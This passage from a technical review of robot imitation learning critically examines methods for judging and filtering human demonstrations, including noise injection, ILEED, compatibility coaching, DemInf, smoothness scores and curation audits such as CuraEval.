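The researchers added Gaussian noise in one of two ways. *System noise* disturbs the motion, so the recorded action is still the one the controller intended. *Policy noise* disturbs the controller's action, so the recording contains the mistake. In the Square task, they compared system noise of 0.2 with policy noise of 0.02 because these levels give similar state coverage. If only state coverage mattered, the two datasets should be equally useful.

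With 50 episodes of data and system noise of 0.2 during testing, policies trained with system noise succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for those trained with the matched policy noise. With 200 episodes, the success rates were 82.0% and 73.0%. The smaller gap fits the idea that a learner can average out mistakes if it has enough examples. But each figure is an average over only three datasets, and the 9-point gap is less than twice its standard error.

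The results in the appendix are less clear-cut than those in the main text. This table shows success rates on Square with 200 episodes, at two levels of system noise during testing.

| Noise in the data (system / policy) | Test noise 0.05: system | Test noise 0.05: policy | Test noise 0.2: system | Test noise 0.2: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 / 0.005 | 55.7% | 69.0% | 27.0% | 34.0% |
| 0.1 / 0.01 | 69.7% | 80.7% | 57.3% | 57.7% |
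| 0.2 / 0.02 | 67.7% | 62.3% | 82.0% | 73.0% |

At the two lower levels, policy noise did at least as well as system noise. With only 50 episodes, policy noise of 0.01 still beat system noise of 0.1 at every test level, so plentiful data does not fully explain the result. The paper's description of policy noise as substantially worse when data are scarce clearly holds on Square only at the highest matched level.

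The explanation for why too much system noise hurts performance has a similar problem. With 200 episodes and test noise of 0.2, success rose to 82.0% as the noise in the data increased to 0.2, then fell to 54.3% at 0.3. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that coverage had become too thin. If so, more data should have helped, but at data noise of 0.3, policies trained on 50 episodes did better than policies trained on 200 at all five test noise levels (for example, 64.7% against 54.3% at test noise of 0.2). Something other than thin coverage probably contributed, or the results vary a lot between datasets.

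The PMObstacle results fit the theory better. With only ten episodes, success ranged from 78.0% to 88.7% when the data contained policy noise, and from 87.7% to 100% when it contained system noise. When the data combined policy noise with a fixed system noise of 0.03, success was at least 93.3% in every case. Even here, more policy noise did not steadily lower success. At the lowest test noise, success rose from 78.0% to 88.3% as the policy noise increased fourfold. Transformers, which can represent more complicated behaviour than the simple networks in the main experiments, had similar trouble with noisy data.

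Later theory gives a stronger reason to disturb the robot during data collection. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In some of these systems, no algorithm can prevent this growth using the expert's ordinary demonstrations alone. The paper proves that adding noise while the robot executes the expert's actions can prevent it, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. The noise exposes the directions in which errors would otherwise grow.

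Adding noise to the robot's motors is also more practical than following the 2023 paper's advice to demonstrators, which is to choose paths with high system noise as long as the overall spread of states stays below some threshold. An engineer can adjust the amount of motor noise, but the paper does not explain how to set the threshold.

### Measurements on human demonstrations

Belkhale and colleagues finally measured the robomimic demonstrations on Square and on Can, in which the robot moves a can to a bin. They could not study transition diversity, because the simulator added no noise when people recorded these demonstrations. To estimate action consistency, they grouped each state with the other recorded states within a fixed distance and measured how much the actions in the group varied. They also measured *state similarity*, the average size of these groups as a fraction of the dataset.

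| Task and measurement | Proficient | Better | Okay | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square: success of cloned policy | 58% | 36% | 12% | 2% |
| Square: action variance | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.061 |
| Square: average length in steps | 150 | 190 | 250 | 350 |
| Can: success of cloned policy | 96% | 56% | 40% | 22% |
| Can: action variance | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| Can: average length in steps | 115 | 140 | 180 | 300 |

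The paper offers only weak evidence for its conclusion that higher action variance often accompanies lower success. On Square, the worst operators' data had the lowest variance and produced a policy that almost never worked. The rank correlation between variance and success is +0.4 on Square and −0.4 on Can, but four groups per task are too few for either figure to be reliable.

Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the measure misses conflicting strategies. They saw the worse operators grasp different parts of the nut instead of its handle. A choice like this affects the task many steps later, and the variance of actions at a single moment may not reveal it.

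Another explanation is that the measure gives a variance of zero to any state with no neighbours, because that state forms a group of one. An operator who wanders into states that nobody else visits can therefore appear perfectly consistent. The groups were very small on Square, where multiplying state similarity by the number of recorded steps gives an average of about 2.5 to 4.3 states per group, including the state itself.

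Many of these neighbours may come from consecutive moments in the same demonstration. At twenty commands a second, a slow operator produces a series of almost identical states with almost identical actions. In that case, operating slowly would improve the score, and the score would be a poor measure of whether different demonstrations agree.

Dataset size also complicates the comparison. The proficient set is twice as large as each of the others, and Mandlekar and colleagues found that policies for Square perform substantially worse when trained on half the data. Size may therefore explain some of the gap between 58% and 36%. Belkhale and colleagues acknowledge that size affects the measurements too. State similarity on Square is less than half as high in the proficient set as in the "better" set, although experienced people recorded both.

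Dataset size cannot explain the differences among the three groups with 100 demonstrations each, but the training method affects how large those differences look. In the original robomimic study, plain behavioural cloning on Square succeeded 78.7%, 58.7%, 27.3% and 22.0% of the time, with data ranging from the proficient operator's to the worst pair's. The order is the same as in 2023, but the worst pair's data gave 22% instead of 2%. Mandlekar and colleagues reported the best result from each training run, which may explain part of that gap. On Can, their recurrent policy reached 92.0% with the worst pair's data, whereas the 2023 policy reached 22%.

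Belkhale and colleagues present their measurements as a first step and call for better ones. Hejna and colleagues later introduced the lab's DemInf method, which instead estimates how much information a demonstration's states and actions carry about each other. Among the 2023 measurements, only length tracks success in both tasks, and it needs no model of the states or actions. In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) found that length alone separates better from worse operators on Square in about 94% of pairs.

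## Demonstrations from people of unequal skill

Episode length gives each demonstration a single score, but a slow operator may still do part of the task well. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) tries to learn what each demonstrator does well. The method, ILEED, came from a collaboration between Sadigh's group and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Besides the demonstrations, it needs only a record of who gave each one, and it works without rankings, rewards or a simulator.

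### Estimating skill and the best policy together

ILEED assumes that everyone is attempting the same best policy, π*, and departs from it at random. When the demonstrator chooses among a fixed set of actions, the model of person i is

π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) · π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|

where |A| is the number of actions and ρ_i(s), between 0 and 1, is the person's skill in state s. Someone with a skill of 0.6 follows the best policy 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random. For a robot arm, whose commands are continuous, the model keeps the average actions of the best policy and widens the spread around them as skill falls.

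A person's skill in a given state comes from two learned lists of numbers. One gives how much each of several abilities matters in that state, and the other gives how strong the person is in each ability. Training adjusts the skills and the policy together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

Different combinations of skill and policy can explain the same data. Suppose there are two actions, the best policy always chooses the first, and two people have skills of 0.8 and 0.4. They will choose the first action 90% and 70% of the time. They would do the same if the best policy chose it only 90% of the time and their skills were 1 and 0.5, so no amount of data from that state is enough to tell the two cases apart.

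Beliaev and colleagues prove that, when states require overlapping abilities, the best policy can be recovered from data across those states under certain conditions. One condition is that the learner already knows which abilities each state requires. The proof doesn't cover most of their experiments, in which each person had one skill level for all states, because scaling everyone's skill by the same factor still fits the data. This probably does little harm in practice, since the explanations that fit the data differ in how random the best policy is but not in which action it favours.

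Systematic errors are a bigger problem. If every operator swings wide before approaching the nut, ILEED will learn the wide swing as the best policy. A consistent error by one operator can also mislead it. Suppose one operator goes straight to the nut with an unsteady hand, so that the sideways position averages 0 mm with a standard deviation of 5 mm, while another always takes a 10 mm detour with a standard deviation of 1 mm. If the model fits a single average action to equal amounts of data from each, the best fit is 9.9 mm. Because the model cannot represent a consistent error, it rates the steadier operator as the more skilled one.

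### What ILEED gained

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. The total of 23 matches the 16 settings in simple simulated gridworlds plus the seven on robomimic's Square task. ILEED was behind in two of the gridworld settings, but the published figures show a tie in eight of the other 21.

ILEED sometimes won by a large margin. In a gridworld with moving obstacles, where only one of ten demonstrators was competent, it earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning. The incompetent demonstrators acted almost entirely at random, which matches the model's assumption. The Square results are more informative because people made the mistakes in those demonstrations.

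| Operators on Square | Demonstrations | Recurrent cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay | 100 | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better | 100 | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All | 300 | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED gained 7 to 8 points on the groups with a single skill label, 3 to 4 on the pairs and nothing on the full mixture. If it worked mainly by discounting the weaker operators, it should have gained most on the mixed groups. The single-label groups are also the smallest, which may have left more room to improve, but the pattern is still not good evidence that the skill estimates caused the gains.

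Letting skill vary by state, the most distinctive part of the method, mattered in only one experiment. In that experiment, three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three gridworld tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.19 for a version of ILEED that gave each demonstrator a single skill level. Letting skill vary by state did not help on the robot data collected from humans.

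### Coaching people as they demonstrate

ILEED has to work with whatever people recorded. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, intervene earlier. They start with a base policy trained on one proficient operator's demonstrations and score each new action against it:

M(s, a) = 1 − min((π_base(s) − a)² / λ, 1) if novelty(s) < η, and 1 otherwise

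The base policy consists of five networks, and *novelty* is the standard deviation of their predictions. When the networks agree, the state is familiar and a new action scores lower the more it differs from their prediction, but when they disagree, any action gets the full score. The squared difference at which the score reaches zero, λ, was 0.4 on Square, so a squared difference of 0.1 in a familiar state gives a score of 0.75. The researchers needed an example of a compatible demonstration and an incompatible one to set the two thresholds.

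They first used the score as a filter. The base policy on Square succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding a fourth operator's demonstrations cut this to 27.3%, and filtering those demonstrations brought it back to 37.3%, still no better than the base policy. Adding the most compatible operator's demonstrations instead raised success to 54.3% without the filter and 61.0% with it.

Adding filtered data sometimes made the policy worse, although the paper states that it leaves the policy at least as good as before. When a simulated robot had to put a hammer in a drawer, the base policy succeeded 24.7% of the time, but adding filtered data from the two least compatible operators lowered its success rate to 12.0% and 4.0%.

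To coach participants, Gandhi and colleagues showed them five examples of the base operator's style, then a green or red light as they worked. If more than 5% of a demonstration's actions scored zero, the system rejected it and replayed the worst parts beside a similar demonstration from the base operator.

| Task | Participants | Base policy | After uncoached data | After coached data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
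| Round nut on peg (simulated) | 16 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in drawer (simulated) | 4 | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Egg from pan to plate (real arm) | 4 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |

The paper's introduction summarises this as a gain of up to 25% with coaching and a 20% decrease without it, though the egg task shows a fall of 30 points. In the two smaller studies, everyone gave uncoached demonstrations first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The round-nut study randomly assigned people to be coached or not. A t-test on its sixteen individual results gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is reasonable evidence that coaching itself helps.

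The egg task also shows that faster demonstrations do not always produce a better policy. The base operator tipped the pan forwards, while uncoached participants tended to tilt it sideways. The uncoached demonstrations were shorter than the base operator's (264 steps on average, against 307) but made the policy much worse. Coached participants averaged 278 steps.

The method treats the first operator's way of doing the task as correct, which Gandhi and colleagues call their biggest assumption. In their example, the system would steer everyone towards the first operator's preference for putting milk or cereal in the bowl first. It would also steer people towards that operator's bad habits. Unfamiliar states always get the highest score, so the score cannot reveal a mistake in a situation the first operator never encountered.

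### Ranking demonstrations by mutual information

DemInf, the 2025 method from Hejna and colleagues, does without a base operator. It ranks demonstrations by their contribution to the *mutual information* between states and actions, which is how much knowing the state helps to predict the action:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

Mutual information is H(A) − H(A|S), where H(A) is the entropy of the actions over the whole dataset and H(A|S) is the entropy that remains once the state is known. Suppose the nut is on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If an operator always reaches towards it, H(A) is 1 bit and H(A|S) is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the operator reaches left or right at random, both entropies are 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. An operator who always reaches left also scores 0, because H(A) is 0. The H(A) term is there to exclude this behaviour,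 which is perfectly predictable but ignores the nut.

Real states and actions are continuous, so DemInf compresses them with neural networks and estimates the information from neighbouring data points. For each recorded pair, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest pair, where two pairs are close only if both their states and their actions are close. It then counts how many recorded states lie within that distance, ignoring actions, and how many recorded actions do, ignoring states. The lower these counts are, the higher the pair's score. If people act differently in similar states, the k-th nearest pair is farther away, more states fall within that distance, and the score drops.

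DemInf averages these scores over each demonstration and drops whole demonstrations. Dropping individual moments would be risky because the exact time a gripper closes is hard to predict. On Square, even the better operators' scores were lowest during the grasp.

The method assumes that every demonstration succeeds. It can also score long pauses highly, since doing nothing is easy to predict, so Hejna and colleagues advise removing pauses first. The formula suggests that if most operators take a detour and a few go straight, the few will conflict with their neighbours and score badly, even though their route is better.

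Hejna and colleagues report that filtering with DemInf improved policies on robomimic by 5–10%. On the Square task with camera images, it was the only method that beat training on all the data. It also did best at picking out low-rated demonstrations by novices on a two-armed robot. On a real-world task of putting a pen in a cup, however, training on all the data worked slightly better than training on the half that DemInf selected, although that half worked much better than a random half. The poor demonstrations in that dataset were apparently worth keeping, even though the operators had made them badly on purpose.

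### Smoothness, or just speed?

The scores that Kulkarni and colleagues proposed in 2026 take much less computation. *Spectral arc length* breaks the hand's speed over time into frequencies and penalises a jagged spectrum. *Trajectory-envelope distance* measures how far the motion strays from a smoothed copy of itself, which the method fits separately to each stretch between gripper openings and closings. Neither score requires training a policy, but both assume someone has already removed the failed demonstrations. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a demonstration can be smooth and still be poor.

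On the Square task, training on all 300 demonstrations gave a 76% success rate. Training on only the 50 best gave 75% when they were chosen by the envelope score and 72% when they were chosen by spectral arc length. On the two-armed Transport task, the 50 best by spectral arc length gave 55%, compared with 39% for all the data. When a real arm pushed a block, training on the half of the demonstrations chosen by the envelope score gave 88%, compared with 68% for all of them and an average of 59% for random halves.

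Bassi found that spectral arc length is largely a measure of duration. On Can, it distinguished better operators from worse ones in 95% of pairs, but so did episode length alone. Among demonstrations of similar length, it distinguished them in only 63% of pairs, and the margin of error included chance. Average jerk, the cruder measure that spectral arc length was supposed to improve on, distinguished them in 90%. That comparison included only seven demonstrations by the worse operators, but Bassi found the same reversal on Square.

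Bassi also tried the scores on 3,900 machine-generated Can demonstrations, of which only 18% succeeded. A policy cloned from the half chosen by the envelope score succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for one cloned from a random half. This is probably because failed attempts often hovered in place, which is easy to smooth, while successful ones involved large movements. Kulkarni and colleagues did not intend the score for data with failures, and Bassi reimplemented it from their description, so the result is more a warning against using the score on such data than evidence against the score itself.

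The choice of policy can also change whether selecting by low jerk beats random selection. With the same cloned policy, low-jerk selection gave 33%, slightly below random. With a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, it gave 21%, compared with 12% for random.

### Planted defects

A researcher who plants the defects knows which demonstrations are bad. In Bedi's early-release test, filtering with the best of seven scores raised success from 36.0% to 48.0%, well short of the 62.7% for clean data. That score compared each demonstration with its nearest neighbours, using both the arm's path and the commands it received. Filtering by smoothness gave 27.3%, although with three training runs that is not clearly worse than no filtering.

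A second audit, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), used a more realistic simulator and found that the score that best detected defects did not produce the best policy. A score based on when the gripper opened rated clean demonstrations above defective ones in 80% of pairs, but the resulting policy succeeded only 13.3% of the time. A score that compared the arm's path with the average clean path did so in 64% of pairs, and its policy succeeded 90.0% of the time.

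In this unusual set-up, only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were clean, and 60 were kept under every score, so each policy was trained on at least 44 defective ones. The filters could only change which defective ones remained. Success still ranged from 3.3% to 91.1%, possibly because a small shift in the share of "open" commands was enough to change whether the policy let go. The successful path score also relied on outside information, a reference set of demonstrations known to be clean.

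Episode length confounded the scores here too. Defective episodes ran to the 500-step limit, while clean ones ended after about 325 steps, and five of the scores separated the two perfectly. Once Bedi cut every episode to 324 steps, the same five ranked only 44% to 76% of pairs correctly, with path length at exactly 50%. Bedi's third audit, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), tried scoring each phase of a task with the measure that suited it best. This was never the best strategy on any of the three tasks, because the phases without a defect diluted the signal from the phase that had one.

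### Comparing selections with a random subset

Filtering changes both the quality and the amount of data. To separate these effects, *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared each selection with a random subset of the same size, using the robomimic demonstrations by six people. The methods it tested included CUPID, which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2025. CUPID runs a trained policy, records which attempts succeed, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to its successes and failures. It therefore needs success labels for the robot's own attempts.

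The table shows how often diffusion policies succeeded on Square. All 300 demonstrations gave 79.7%.

| Selection rule | 75 kept | 150 kept | 225 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Best spectral arc length | 63.3% | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| Lowest jerk | not tested | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| CUPID | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Most varied paths | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

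Keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations clearly beat keeping a random half, but it did not beat keeping all of them. With 28 comparisons against the full dataset, one or two would look significant by chance, so Xu and colleagues corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence for each one. After the correction, no selection significantly outperformed the full dataset. A useful gain is still possible, since the 95% interval for CUPID with 225 demonstrations runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.1.

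Policies trained on the 75 shortest demonstrations did no better than those trained on 75 random ones, even though 60 of the shortest came from the better operators and only three from the worse. This may be partly because short demonstrations contain less data. They averaged 159 steps, compared with 269 in the full dataset, so the policy learned from about 40% fewer state-action pairs. Selecting for variety clearly hurt performance. It kept 51 demonstrations by the worse operators and two by the better ones, apparently because clumsy paths differ from each other more than good ones do.

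CUPID's extra computation brought little benefit here. Scoring took 36 hours of graphics-processor time, and the rankings from three separately trained policies agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.31. A published smoothness score based on the power spectrum of the hand's position effectively measured demonstration length. Xu and colleagues prove that reordering the positions does not change the score, so it cannot detect jerky motion. Its ranking on Square had a correlation of 0.999 with the ranking by length.

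*CuraEval* did not test DemInf, so DemInf's advantage on Square still rests on the original experiments. The smoothness results are harder to reconcile. Kulkarni and colleagues chose 50 demonstrations by a spectral score, and policies trained on them performed nearly as well as policies trained on the full dataset. In *CuraEval*, policies trained on 75 demonstrations chosen by the same score fell 16 points short of the full dataset. That gap is not significant after correction, and Kulkarni and colleagues' policies worked from images and trained for longer.

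The choice of evaluation method can affect measured success as much as the choice of data. Xu and colleagues first reported the best result from each of three training runs, with 50 trials per checkpoint. By that measure, keeping only the shortest 225 demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then evaluated only the final checkpoint of the same runs, with 200 trials and a common random seed. Success was 80.5% with all the data and 79.5% with the shortest 225. Because they changed the choice of checkpoint, the number of trials and the seeding together, it is unclear which change removed the gain.

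If a policy's true success rate is 80%, the rate measured over 50 trials has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points due to chance, so picking the checkpoint with the best score favours lucky results. Gandhi and colleagues chose their simulated policies this way, which makes their smaller filtering gains less certain. Hejna and colleagues used a steadier measure for their image-based robomimic tests. They ran 200 trials for each of three policies after a fixed 100,000 training steps.
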